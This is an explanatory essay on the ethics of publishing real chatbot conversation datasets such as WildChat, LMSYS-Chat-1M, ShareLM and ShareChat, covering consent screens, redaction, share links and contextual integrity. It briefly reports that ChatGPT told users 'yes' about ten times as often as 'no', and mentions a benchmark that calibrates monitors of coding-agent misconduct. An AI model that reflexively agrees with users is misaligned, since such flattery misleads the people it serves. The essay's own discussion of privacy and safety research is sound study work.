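# The research ethics of public datasets of real chatbot conversations

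## What the datasets contain and what researchers do with them

A conversation dataset is a released collection of conversations that real people had with chatbots for their own purposes, such as fixing code, drafting a letter or writing fiction. Since 2023 researchers have published several million of these conversations, and most of them are free to download. Other researchers use them to train language models (the systems that generate a chatbot's replies), to test how safely those models behave, and to study what people use them for. The people in these conversations either accepted publication in exchange for a free chatbot or had put a conversation online themselves. The ethical problem is what researchers owe these people, and it falls first on the curator, the person or group that collects, cleans and releases a dataset.

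### What one record contains

The record below is invented, but its fields follow those of WildChat, a dataset of conversations with OpenAI's models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) distributes the dataset.

| Field | Value in the invented record |
|---|---|
| Conversation identifier | A string of letters and digits |
| Timestamp | 14 March 2024, 23:52 |
| Model | GPT-4 |
| Text | Two messages from the user and two replies, in order |
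| Language | English |
| Country and state | Ireland, Connacht |
| Hashed IP address | 9f2c07…e41b |
| Browser header | Firefox on an Android phone; preferred languages Polish, then English |
| Moderation labels | Nothing flagged |
| Redaction label | Yes, one name |

The user has pasted in a letter to her employer and wants it shorter. A placeholder has replaced her name at the start of the letter. In the rest, she explains that she is the only evening pharmacist in a small harbour town, has begun treatment for alcohol dependence, and needs six weeks off.

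Her name was a personal identifier, a detail that points directly to a person, like an email address or phone number. (Engineers often write PII, for personally identifiable information.) Redaction means removing or masking such details before release, usually with software. Her treatment is a sensitive disclosure, meaning that it could harm her if people knew of it, whether or not anyone can tell who she is. Redaction software searches mainly for names, numbers and addresses, so the treatment stays in the text. The remark about the pharmacy also stays because it contains no personal identifier, although many people in her town could identify her from it.

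Alongside the text, the records contain a hashed IP address, a header and moderation labels. An IP address is the number that identifies a device's or household's internet connection. The curator uses a hash function to turn it into a string that cannot easily be converted back. The same address always produces the same string, so two records with the same string probably come from the same connection. The header is technical information that a browser sends with every request. Moderation labels come from a classifier, a program that scores each message for categories such as harassment or self-harm.

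Some curators release less. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published an identifier, the model's name, the text, a language tag and moderation labels for each conversation, but no location or hashed address. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 54,427 of the million conversations, 863 of them for self-harm, and the researchers expected the true number of harmful conversations to be higher.

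### The main datasets

Some curators run a chatbot themselves. Zheng and colleagues offered 25 models on a free website that required no registration, but visitors had to accept terms of use allowing publication of their conversations. WildChat's curators offered free access to OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, to users who agreed to the release of their conversations.

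Other curators gather conversations that took place elsewhere. People used ShareGPT, a browser extension, to publish their own ChatGPT conversations. For *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) merged several existing datasets and added their own extension, which keeps each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours so that the user can delete it before upload. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for share links, the web addresses that a chatbot service creates when a user chooses to share a conversation. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers coding agents, which are programs that edit files and run commands for a programmer. It contains session logs that developers had opted to record and publish alongside their code.

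WildChat's curators have given two totals for their first large release, 1,039,785 and 1,009,245. The table uses the larger, as do Potts and Sudhof in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). The dates for both WildChat releases come from *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026).

| Dataset | Size | Dates | Where the conversations come from | Figures from |
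|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Over 400,000 conversations collected, 90,000 published | Ended by 2024 | Browser extension for ChatGPT users | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations, 210,479 users | April to August 2023 | Free website with 25 models | Zheng and colleagues |
| WildChat-1M | 1,039,785 conversations | April 2023 to May 2024 | Free GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chatbots | *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* |
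| WildChat-4.8M | 3,199,860 conversations in the main public version, 1,833,730 users | April 2023 to July 2025 | The same service, with newer models added | Yan and colleagues |
| ShareLM | Over 2.3 million conversations | Still growing in 2024 | Earlier datasets, plus a browser extension | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | April 2023 to October 2025 | Share links from five chatbot services | Yan and colleagues |
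| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 code repositories | Eight months to September 2026 | Logs that developers published with their code | Baumann and colleagues |

Adding these rows up would count some conversations more than once, because ShareLM includes WildChat-1M and the later WildChat release repeats much of the earlier one. Suh, Raj and colleagues found 758,979 conversations in both WildChat releases (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026). The "4.8M" in the later release's name also includes about 1.54 million toxic conversations that the main public version leaves out. The dataset files also change over time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a language-filtered release of ShareChat, downloaded in August 2026, that held 129,584 conversations.

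The user counts are even less reliable, because a "user" here is in practice an IP address. A family sharing one connection may count as one user, and a person with a phone and an office computer may count as two. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports over 2.6 million users for nearly 4.7 million WildChat conversations, and nearly 95 per cent of them have a single conversation. That leaves roughly 130,000 users with two or more conversations each, whose privacy depends on what all their conversations reveal together.

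### Why researchers wanted real conversations

The companies behind the popular chatbots have far more conversation data than any university, and they don't share it. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to competition and the data's proprietary nature. They add that most groups can't afford to run a rival service, and that users have little reason to visit one with weaker models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, writing from the perspective of open-source development, complain that companies improve their models with their users' conversations while everyone else falls behind.

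Companies publish studies of their own users, but in summary form. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three of them, by Anthropic and OpenAI on about a million conversations each and by Microsoft on about 200,000. All three sort the conversations into categories of work and report the categories. Outsiders cannot rerun the analyses. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), Hicke and Tomlinson studied how people's use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changes over time. They could not release the Copilot data, so they repeated their analyses on WildChat, which anyone can download. Probably the best argument for open data is that it lets people with no stake in a company check what the company reports.

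Researchers could instead write test prompts themselves or pay people to chat. But paid chats evidently differ from those of ordinary users, so a model tested only on them has not been tested on messages from ordinary users. Suh and Chang took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, deleted redaction placeholders and similar marks, and trained a classifier to tell from the user's messages alone which dataset a conversation came from. It was right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. It did best on a collection from Anthropic in which paid crowdworkers chatted under instructions, recognising 86 per cent of those conversations.

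The same experiment is evidence against treating any of the other datasets as representative of ordinary use. Given only ShareGPT and ShareChat, which both consist of conversations that users chose to share, Suh and Chang's classifier told them apart 87 per cent of the time. How people came to be in a dataset affects what it contains. Ai2 warns that WildChat drew mostly developers and others connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site with accounts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some users had little money or lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned.

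Much of the material is also repetitive. When Suh, Raj and colleagues removed conversations with frequently repeated openings from the later version of WildChat, about 248,000 of roughly a million English conversations remained. Hicke and Tomlinson left conversations from September 2024 onwards out of their main analysis because daily conversation counts spiked in ways that did not look like human use.

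Careful researchers limit their claims accordingly. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, does not estimate how often AI users in general discuss politics. *AI Fiction in the Wild* describes WildChat as unrepresentative but still likely the best public dataset, which seems fair.

### What researchers use them for

One early use of the datasets was to build moderation tools. Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model on flagged messages from their own dataset to recognise harmful content and explain why it was harmful. On a difficult test of 110 messages, its score rose from 0.35 to 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. The test was small, but the result mattered to anyone reluctant to send private messages to an outside company for screening. The curators left unsafe conversations in the release because they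 are among the most useful records for safety research.

Researchers have since used the datasets for more ambitious safety tests. Before releasing a model, OpenAI predicts how it will misbehave by using recent private ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow this. Outside evaluators don't have these conversations, so in 2026 OpenAI tested whether WildChat could be used instead. Its researchers took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five recent models each write a new final reply, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. They had reason to expect WildChat to differ from private traffic, since people who volunteer their chats may hold back the sensitive ones and the way people use chatbots has changed since 2023. SWE-chat serves a similar purpose for coding agents. Baumann and colleagues list several safety projects that used it within months of its first release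 in April 2026. One of them, SLEIGHT-Bench, uses the sessions as examples of harmless activity to calibrate software that monitors agents for misconduct.

Studies of behaviour are the most varied group. Potts and Sudhof searched 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures that users do not notice. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) extracted 587,568 conversations containing code to see what programmers ask for and how good the answers are. Other studies examine political talk and fiction. Much of this work would be hard to do any other way because few people would agree to let a researcher watch them write erotica, for example.

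The conversations also serve as training material. For *WildChat-50M* (2025), Feuer and Hegde had more than 50 open models answer WildChat's prompts and built a training set from the results. Other groups train a model to play the user, so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) prepared WildChat for this partly by removing every conversation that mentioned four characters from a particular video game, to exclude one very prolific user.

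### The ethical questions a record meets

That user has no name in the dataset, but the researchers still recognised the person's work. Linking means establishing that two conversations come from the same person, without necessarily knowing who that is. Re-identification goes further and attaches a real identity to a record from which the curator had removed the personal identifiers. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, linked WildChat conversations that seemed to come from one person using several IP addresses, but did not try to identify anyone. It also acknowledged that the conversations often contain private or identifying information. Linking may do no harm by itself, but each linked conversation adds information that a less scrupulous reader could use to identify the person.

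Informed consent and ethics review are supposed to protect people from this kind of exposure. Informed consent is agreement given freely by someone who understands what the researchers will do, what the risks are, and how to withdraw. Ethics review is done by a committee that examines research on people, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB). ShareChat and ShareLM report that a board approved their work, and Stanford's board reviewed SWE-chat and declared it exempt.

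The first question is whether the pharmacist understood what she was accepting when she agreed to publication, since it was nearly midnight and the text on the screen may have been in her second language. If she had instead sent the conversation to a friend by share link, the question would be whether a stranger may collect it. The second question is how much the redaction software misses. Once the record is public, someone may link it to her other conversations through the hashed address or her writing style, or may work out who she is from the harbour town and the evening shift.

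People in distress may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, such as how much they drink, when they are in a poor state to weigh a consent form. A developer may then train a model on the conversation, and a model that has memorised a passage can repeat it to strangers. The curator has to consider all of this when choosing between an open download, controlled access (release only to approved researchers who sign an agreement on use) and a summary that contains no conversations. Someone else may need to review that choice before it takes effect, and people disagree about whether existing ethics boards and data protection law are adequate for this.

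## How chatbot services obtain users' consent to publication

The pharmacist had to agree to publication before she could paste in her letter. Whether that was informed consent depends on what the curators told her (information), whether she understood it (understanding), whether she was free to refuse (voluntariness), how closely her agreement matched what the curators later did (specificity), and whether she could take it back (withdrawal). WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareLM asked their users in different ways, and each falls short on at least one of these criteria.

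### Three procedures

Visitors to WildChat's chatbot first saw a notice of about 200 words with four numbered terms. Under these terms, the curators could collect the conversation and technical details such as browser type and IP address, and use them for research, security and new products, including commercial ones. They could also publish this material or share it with third parties, and keep it "for as long as necessary". Visitors who clicked "I Agree" then got a pop-up with one sentence: "By clicking 'OK', I agree that my data may be published or shared." The chat box opened only for those who clicked OK.

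This wording comes from the chatbot's public code. WildChat's curator, Yuntian Deng, edited the consent section at least once, so some users may have seen a different version. The code kept no record of who had agreed, so returning visitors had to agree again.

For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues treat users' acceptance of their website's terms of use as consent to publish their conversations. Those terms have changed over the years. In a version from 2024 or later, headed *Chat with Open Large Language Models*, the operators asked users not to upload private information and reserved the right to distribute the conversations under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse them if they credit the source.

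A company called Arena now runs the successor to that website, under much longer terms. Under its *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), people agree to the terms simply by browsing the site. They grant the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to their content, accept that they have no expectation of privacy, and promise not to enter medical or financial information. In its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Arena more usefully warns users not to submit anything sensitive they would not want shared publicly, because others may copy it, but also reserves the right to publish personal information. Yet in its *FAQ*, Arena promises to de-identify any data it shares publicly, so users who read only the FAQ will be more reassured than those who read the policy.

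ShareLM's browser extension records conversations that people have on other organisations' chatbots. After installing it, the user confirms the terms and receives a random ID, without registering. A banner at the top of each supported chatbot page shows that recording is on, and the user can click to pause it. The extension waits 24 hours before uploading each conversation, during which the user can reread it or publish it immediately. If the user does nothing, the extension uploads it when the delay ends.

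Don-Yehiya and colleagues give their names and an email address in the terms, and warn that someone may identify users from the content of their conversations. Users can ask for removal at any time through a contact form, but the researchers add that somebody will very likely have saved an earlier copy of the data by then. Uninstalling the extension does not delete data it has already uploaded. One flaw in the terms is that they describe the extension as collecting conversations with open models, although it also works on ChatGPT.

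| Part of consent | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Collection, use, publication and retention, but no risks | Whatever the terms of use contained at the time | Purpose, researchers' names, risk of identification, survival of old copies |
| Understanding | Two clicks, no check | One acceptance, no check | Terms, answers to common questions and a recording banner, no check |
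| Voluntariness | No chatbot without agreement | No chatbot without agreement | Users keep their usual chatbot either way |
| Specificity | Everything typed after agreeing | Everything typed after accepting | Users can withhold single conversations |
| Withdrawal | No route on the consent screen | No route in the curators' account of consent | Contact form, which cannot recall old copies |

### What "may be published or shared" tells a user

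WildChat's curators told users in the notice that their conversations might be published, and repeated this in the pop-up, where even someone who had skipped the notice would probably see it. But the wording leaves out who will be able to read the conversations and in what form. People used to clicking through cookie notices may well take "shared" to mean passed to a partner company. "May" is also too weak, since the curators offered the free chatbot in order to build a dataset. A franker version would be: "Anyone will be able to download what you type here, and we cannot get it back."

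A pharmacist who agrees to publication before she writes anything may start with a question about a spreadsheet. Twenty minutes later she may ask for help with a letter about her sick leave, with nothing on the page to remind her that the letter will be public too. Such disclosures are predictable. Of the 300 American ChatGPT users surveyed in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 47 per cent had used the chatbot for health or wellness advice and about 27 per cent for mental health support.

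*Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in WildChat, found information it describes as alarmingly sensitive, all of it from people who had passed the consent screen. They may not have understood what they had agreed to, or they may equally have understood it and felt safe because they had not given their names. The conversations alone cannot show which is true, and nobody can now contact the users to survey them.

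### How much people read and understand

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 British users of commercial chatbots in *Hoovered up as a data point*. They did not mention privacy when recruiting, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Only 24 per cent had read the privacy policy or terms of a chatbot they used. About 29 per cent knew that they could opt out of having their conversations used for training, and 7 per cent had done so. These figures are self-reported and may be too high.

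Many also expected that they could take back what they had shared. Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock-up of an opt-out setting, and 36 per cent believed that it would also remove what the model had already learned from them. Almost half expected that deleting their chats would do this within a few days. People who expect this will probably assume that a published conversation can also be withdrawn.

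*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot companies' privacy policies require college-level reading ability and remain highly vague. Stanford (2025) objects that people must accept these policies to use the product, however hard they are to read.

None of these studies tested a conversation dataset's own consent screen, and there are reasons to expect better results from one. WildChat's notice takes about a minute to read, and its pop-up takes a few seconds. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers interested in language models, who are more likely than the average ChatGPT user to know what a public dataset is. But even an attentive reader might not understand the notice's phrase "request headers". *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey about chatbots in group chats. Many participants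 underestimated how much the bots could access, especially metadata, which is information about a message rather than its text.

Curators could use a short survey to test whether users understand the consent screen. Right after users click to agree, the curators could ask a few hundred of them who will be able to read the conversation and whether they can delete it later. If most answered wrongly, the curators would need to rewrite the screen before collecting a million conversations.

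### Free access as payment

An undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it leads people to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Paying research participants is normal, so only the size or kind of a reward can make it undue. The reward for WildChat's users was access to a model. In 2023, ChatGPT users could use GPT-3.5 for free in countries where OpenAI offered it, but they paid $20 a month for GPT-4. Free access to GPT-4 seems unlikely to be an undue inducement for someone who could easily afford the subscription.

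Tran and colleagues asked how willing people would be to give chatbots access to their personal data in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, willingness to give access to chatbot history averaged 61, compared with 63 when the reward was more personalised answers. The subscription raised willingness to give access to email from 17 to 25, still well below neutral. A valuable reward therefore does not seem to remove people's reservations. But the question was hypothetical and concerned access by a chatbot, which is much less to agree to than publication.

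The offer matters more to users who have little money or live in countries where ChatGPT is banned. WildChat seems to have had some of both, and they may have had no other access to a model of that quality. The exchange was not coercive, because the curators took nothing away from anyone who refused. But these users may have been the least able to refuse, so curators should not read their agreement as indifference to privacy.

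A more serious difficulty is the kind of reward users receive. A survey participant usually gets the same fee whatever she writes, whereas a chatbot gives better help the more the user tells it. The pharmacist had to paste in her letter to have it shortened. She therefore had every reason to be frank when frankness was risky, and her only alternative was to leave.

Curators could remove much of this pressure by letting people use the chatbot without contributing every conversation. The draft service terms in *Terms and Privacy* do this with a separate, explicit opt-in for adding conversations to a shared pool of data. The drawback for a curator who pays OpenAI for every reply is that many users would take the free model and contribute nothing. ShareLM avoids this problem because it does not offer model access in exchange for conversations, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that it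 does not yet have many users. Free access looks like a fair exchange if users can choose whether to contribute. Without that choice, it is probably fair for someone fixing code but doubtful for someone writing about an illness.

### Agreeing once and agreeing each time

The users of all three services gave broad consent, which means they agreed to future studies of a general kind without being told about each one. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for medical research, often rely on broad consent because they cannot predict how scientists will use a sample in ten years.

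The case for broad consent is just as good for chatbot conversations. Nobody in 2023 could have told WildChat's users that OpenAI would replay their conversations in 2026 to predict how new models misbehave. If that study had required fresh consent, OpenAI could not have run it, because WildChat has no contact addresses for its users. There would have been less outside evidence about AI safety, with no obvious benefit to most of the people in the dataset.

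A biobank normally keeps control of its samples, and a committee decides which researchers may use them. Donors' broad consent is reasonable partly because of this review. Nobody reviews the uses of a dataset that anyone can download. WildChat's users agreed to something nearer to blanket consent, which covers any use by anyone for an unlimited time. Research ethics does allow blanket consent in some cases. Harvard's Personal Genome Project publishes volunteers' genetic data openly, but it made them pass a test on the risks before they could join, which is far more demanding than WildChat's two clicks.

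Asking users about each conversation separately would make their consent more specific, but it matters just as much whether they are asked before or after they write. WildChat users agreed to publication before they had written the text. A ShareLM user can reread a finished conversation the next morning and delete it if it contains identifying details, such as a harbour town and an evening shift. Participants in a data donation study also know what they have written when they consent, because they export their own chat history and give it to researchers under a consent form.

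ShareLM still treats users' silence as consent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues chose this so that users would not tire of pressing a button for every conversation. In a trial with ten people, five reported using the extension's pop-up window to rate or delete conversations. The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion, and the figure combines people who rated conversations with people who deleted them.

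Asking users to choose each time also doesn't guarantee that they choose carefully. ShareGPT's users had to click to share each conversation, but according to Tran and colleagues, the dataset was eventually withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other personal identifiers. People evidently share a conversation for the interesting part and forget what else is in it. Users who do check will tend to delete the conversations about illness, sex or crime that safety researchers most need to see.

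Delaying release so that users can delete their conversations seems worthwhile despite that drawback. A curator who runs a chatbot could do this without requiring accounts by showing each user a private page where they can delete the day's conversations before release.

Conversations are harder to withdraw after release. On a service without accounts, users cannot prove that a conversation is theirs, so a curator cannot safely act on a request to remove it. ShareLM solves this with a random ID that users can quote when they ask for deletion. However, the released data can include the ID, which links all of one person's conversations. Conversations deleted from the next version also remain in copies that others have already downloaded. Curators who publish openly therefore cannot offer full withdrawal, and they should tell users this before they type, as ShareLM's terms do.

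### People who never agreed

Users cannot consent on behalf of other people whose information they share. For example, a pharmacist might paste an email from her manager into a chatbot to ask what he means, and the email might mention a colleague who took sick leave last year. Neither the manager nor the colleague has seen a consent screen. Such cases are probably common, since people often want help with messages from others. *Trust No Bot* gives examples from WildChat in which users disclosed identifiable information about other people as well as themselves.

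Arena forbids users to post anything about an identifiable person without that person's permission. Hardly anyone is likely to ask a colleague's permission before getting help with a reply to his email, so the rule mainly shifts the blame from the company to the user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer slightly more protection by inviting anyone to report conversations that violate other people's privacy. But people can report a conversation only after discovering that it exists, and the colleague would have no reason to look for it.

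Social scientists face a similar problem in interviews, where people talk about their families and neighbours. They don't usually ask permission from everyone mentioned. Instead, they change names and leave out passages before publishing, which works because somebody reads each transcript. Nobody does that for a dataset of a million conversations. Better consent screens do almost nothing for third parties, so any protection has to come from what the curator removes or declines to release.

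Children can click through a consent screen, but research on children normally requires a parent's permission. ShareLM and Arena restrict participation to adults, while WildChat's notice contained no age limit. This difference may matter little in practice, because a service that does not require registration cannot check users' ages, and a child can claim to be an adult. Arena promises to follow the law on deletion if it learns that it has collected a child's data without a parent's consent, but by then others may have copied any conversation it has published.

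Requiring proof of age would keep out some children but end anonymity for every user, which seems unjustified for a research chatbot. Curators could instead leave out conversations in which the user mentions a school year or an age under 18. This would also remove some conversations with teachers and novelists, and would miss children who mention neither.

### The curators' defence

Curators can fairly reply that they ask for more consent than almost anyone else who studies people online. Stanford notes that AI developers have collected enormous amounts of text from the public internet, which can include personal information. Developers usually didn't ask the people who wrote it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares the policies of six large developers, all of which appear to train on their users' chats by default. Curators who require users to agree twice to publication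 before they can use a chatbot are unusually open about its purpose. Arena adds that making conversations public lets other researchers check its rankings of models.

Users' judgements support part of this defence. Tran and colleagues based their survey on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone received ChatGPT conversations for a particular purpose, and rated how appropriate each one was. Ratings fell by about 4 points out of 100 when the scenario stated that nobody had informed the user. WildChat's users did receive notice. Ratings did not differ measurably between scenarios in which users had consented in advance and those in which they had only been told.

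In the same survey, participants gave the release of their conversations an average rating of only about 41, on the disapproving side of neutral, even with consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal identifiers. Ratings were not measurably different when the purpose was a public dataset for AI research or the recipient was a university computer scientist. WildChat's users would probably object less, because they had chosen a service that collected their data in exchange for access, whereas the participants were imagining the release of their ordinary ChatGPT history. Still, the ratings suggest that good intentions and a consent form alone will not persuade most people.

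The comparison with other internet research also leaves out that forum posts were public before researchers collected them, while chatbot conversations become public because the curator publishes them. Tran and colleagues' participants regarded such conversations as more sensitive than emails or social media posts. Companies that train on chats without clearly asking users deserve criticism, but they do not normally put the transcripts online for anyone to download. WildChat's curators asked for consent more openly than those companies do, but publication is also more to ask of users than training.

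A click on their consent screen is therefore good grounds for publishing a question about a spreadsheet, but poor grounds for publishing the pharmacist's letter, even if the click turns out to satisfy data protection law. To release conversations like the letter, a curator needs either to ask the user for consent again, showing them the text, or to add a protection that doesn't depend on the user.

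## Whether conversations reachable by a public link may be collected

Researchers find many conversations without anyone having asked the users about research. A user presses a share button, the chatbot service puts a copy of the conversation on a web page, and a researcher later finds the page. Whether the researcher may collect the conversation depends largely on what the user meant by pressing the button.

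### How a share link works

Conversations with the main commercial chatbots are private by default. When a user of Anthropic's chatbot Claude presses the share button, the service saves a snapshot of the conversation at a unique web address, as Nolan (2026) explains in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*. Most competitors' share buttons work the same way. The link gives no access to the user's account or other conversations, but anyone who has it can read the page, so the user's main protection is that strangers can't guess the address.

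That protection ends once the address appears somewhere public. Search engines use programs called crawlers, which follow links from page to page and add what they find to an index. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, also crawls the web and keeps dated copies of pages in its Wayback Machine, where they can outlast the originals. Share links from one service all begin the same way, so anyone searching an index or archive can find the conversations and download them automatically (scraping).

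The chatbot company can ask search engines to leave shared conversations out of their results. When shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's results in 2025, a Google spokesperson told Ars Technica that search engines do not control which pages are public.

### How ShareGPT and ShareChat collected conversations

ShareGPT's browser extension posted a user's conversation on the ShareGPT website and gave the user a link to share. Other people then copied the posts in bulk, and developers used them to train Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The version of the dataset that Yan and colleagues measured contains 94,145 conversations. Installing a tool made for posting conversations is fairly good evidence that users wanted other people to read them, but not that they expected developers to train on them.

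Yan and colleagues found ShareChat's links in the Internet Archive, then used an automated browser to open each page, click to reveal hidden parts such as the model's reasoning, and save the text. Of the 142,808 conversations, 102,740 came from ChatGPT, 17,305 from Perplexity, 14,415 from Grok, 7,402 from Gemini and 946 from Claude.

The researchers had ethics board approval and redacted the text with Presidio, Microsoft's redaction software. Presidio can recognise names in 11 languages, and they dropped conversations that were mostly in other languages. Their licence allows only non-commercial research and forbids attempts to identify anyone, but the dataset is public, so the ban depends mostly on the good faith of whoever downloads it. Redaction leaves the original page unchanged, and Yan and colleagues point out that researchers can still use the original links to the dropped conversations.

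The researchers noticed that people often post share links on X, Reddit and Discord, but judged that monitoring those sites would be impractical at this scale. Searching an archive is much faster, but an archived address does not show whether the user posted the link to thousands of strangers or sent it to one friend.

WildChat's users knew that researchers were recording them, and Yan and colleagues argue that people who know this may behave differently. ShareChat avoids this problem because its users did not know that researchers would collect their conversations, but that also makes the dataset ethically difficult.

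### The conversations that appeared in search results

In mid-2025, a ChatGPT user who pressed the share button saw a box headed "Public link created". Below was an unticked option, "Make this chat discoverable", explained as "Allows it to be shown in web searches". On 30 July the magazine Fast Company reported that shared conversations were appearing in Google's results. According to *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025), the magazine had found about 4,500.

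Morris (2025) reports in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI at first considered the label "sufficiently clear". Within days it withdrew the option and began removing the pages from search results. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the feature had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things".

Cox (2025) reported that a researcher had scraped nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that were searchable on Google, far more than the first count. OpenAI did not dispute the figure. One user had asked for help with a last message to an ex-girlfriend, and another, the owner of a named business, had asked for a contract.

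After OpenAI worked to remove shared conversations from Google's search results, Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that 110,000 ChatGPT conversations remained in the Wayback Machine. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) gave the figure as more than 100,000. The Wayback Machine's director told Digital Digging that OpenAI had not asked for the conversations to be excluded and that he would probably agree if it did. Hakan noted in the newsletter *Edition 5* that the copies later seemed to be inaccessible, but several people had already downloaded them.

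Grok's users had less warning. Forbes (2025) found that pressing the share button on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also made the page available to search engines, without telling the user. Google estimated that it had indexed more than 370,000 conversations. BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* gives nearly 300,000, from a separate Google search. Both totals are rough, so the difference may mean little. The pages included medical and psychological questions and at least one password. Two users whom Forbes contacted had not known that their conversations were public.

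ChatGPT's users had at least ticked a box, and many commentators could not see how anyone had misunderstood it. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, thinks the confusion was reasonable. The option used the word "discoverable", which is jargon, and users also had to understand that an address can be impossible to guess yet open to anyone who has it. Few people sharing a chat would want it on Google, so users could reasonably assume that the option meant something else. This argument is persuasive, but it does not show how many users were confused and how many wanted other people to find their chats.

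In July 2026, shared Claude conversations appeared in Google search results. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. Anthropic told Nolan that it does not give search engines lists of shared conversations, and that sharing a conversation makes it public and allows others to archive it. The search technique used to find the conversations soon stopped working, but many of the links still opened.

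### What journalists and researchers did with the material

The Washington Post's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* (2025) used the archived copies. Its reporters downloaded 93,268 conversations from a list compiled by Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, and analysed the English ones dated from June 2024 onwards. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*, the reporters found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", a finding OpenAI has little commercial reason to publicise.

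For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in August 2025. A language model found private information in 8 per cent of the 100,342 they could analyse. About three quarters of the individual findings were low-risk, but 247 were critical, a category that includes passwords and identifiable health records.

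The true share may be much higher than 8 per cent. Privacy experts checked a sample of 200 conversations and found private information in 31 of the 117 where the model had found none.

Unlike ShareChat's curators, Mollaeefar and colleagues treated every conversation as confidential, because they took the public backlash as a sign that users had not understood what sharing meant. They ran the analysis on their own computers and read only the 200 conversations they sampled. They also promised not to publish any text, even redacted, and to delete the collection after publication. They acknowledge that this makes their results harder to verify.

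### The case for treating shared pages as public

Yan and colleagues defend their collection on the grounds that users chose to create the links and that the researchers did not bypass any login or enter private accounts. Researchers have long studied forum posts and other public writing without asking each author. With shared conversations, they usually cannot ask, because the page gives no way to contact its author. If researchers did not use these conversations, the public would know less about what chatbots tell people.

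The further argument that copying a page anyone can open does no new harm is weaker, because a page at an unguessable address may have had two readers, while a dataset lets thousands of people read and search the same text. ChatGPT's sharing box also told users that they could manage shared chats "at any time" in their settings. A user who relied on that and later deleted the link would not have deleted the researcher's copy.

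### Contextual integrity applied to one link

Contextual integrity allows a more precise comparison of sharing and publication. It describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the condition of transfer, meaning the terms on which the sender shares it. Suppose the pharmacist sends a friend a share link to her conversation to ask whether the letter sounds right. A curator later finds the page in an archive and publishes it in a dataset.

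| Element | Link sent to the friend | Conversation in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The pharmacist | A curator she has never met |
| Recipient | One friend | Anyone who downloads the dataset |
| Subject | The pharmacist | The pharmacist |
| Type of information | Her treatment, her job and her request for leave | The same, without her name |
| Condition of transfer | In confidence, for advice on the wording | Under a licence for research, with a ban on identifying her |

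Under the norms of the original setting, friends who receive a letter like this are expected to keep it to themselves, and most people would call it a betrayal if this friend posted it online. The new flow has a different sender, recipient and condition of transfer, but the information that could harm her is almost the same. The new flow violates the original norms.

Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new flow of information can still be acceptable if it serves worthwhile purposes well enough to justify the change. Otherwise, nearly every new practice would be unacceptable. Learning how people use chatbots to write to their employers is worthwhile, but a researcher could learn most of this by counting such letters without publishing hers. The theory therefore gives some support to analysing the page confidentially, as Mollaeefar and colleagues did, and much less to releasing the text.

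By contrast, adding a conversation to a dataset changes little when a programmer has posted its share link on Reddit to show a strange answer. The programmer had already shared the conversation with anyone who wanted to read it and was inviting discussion.

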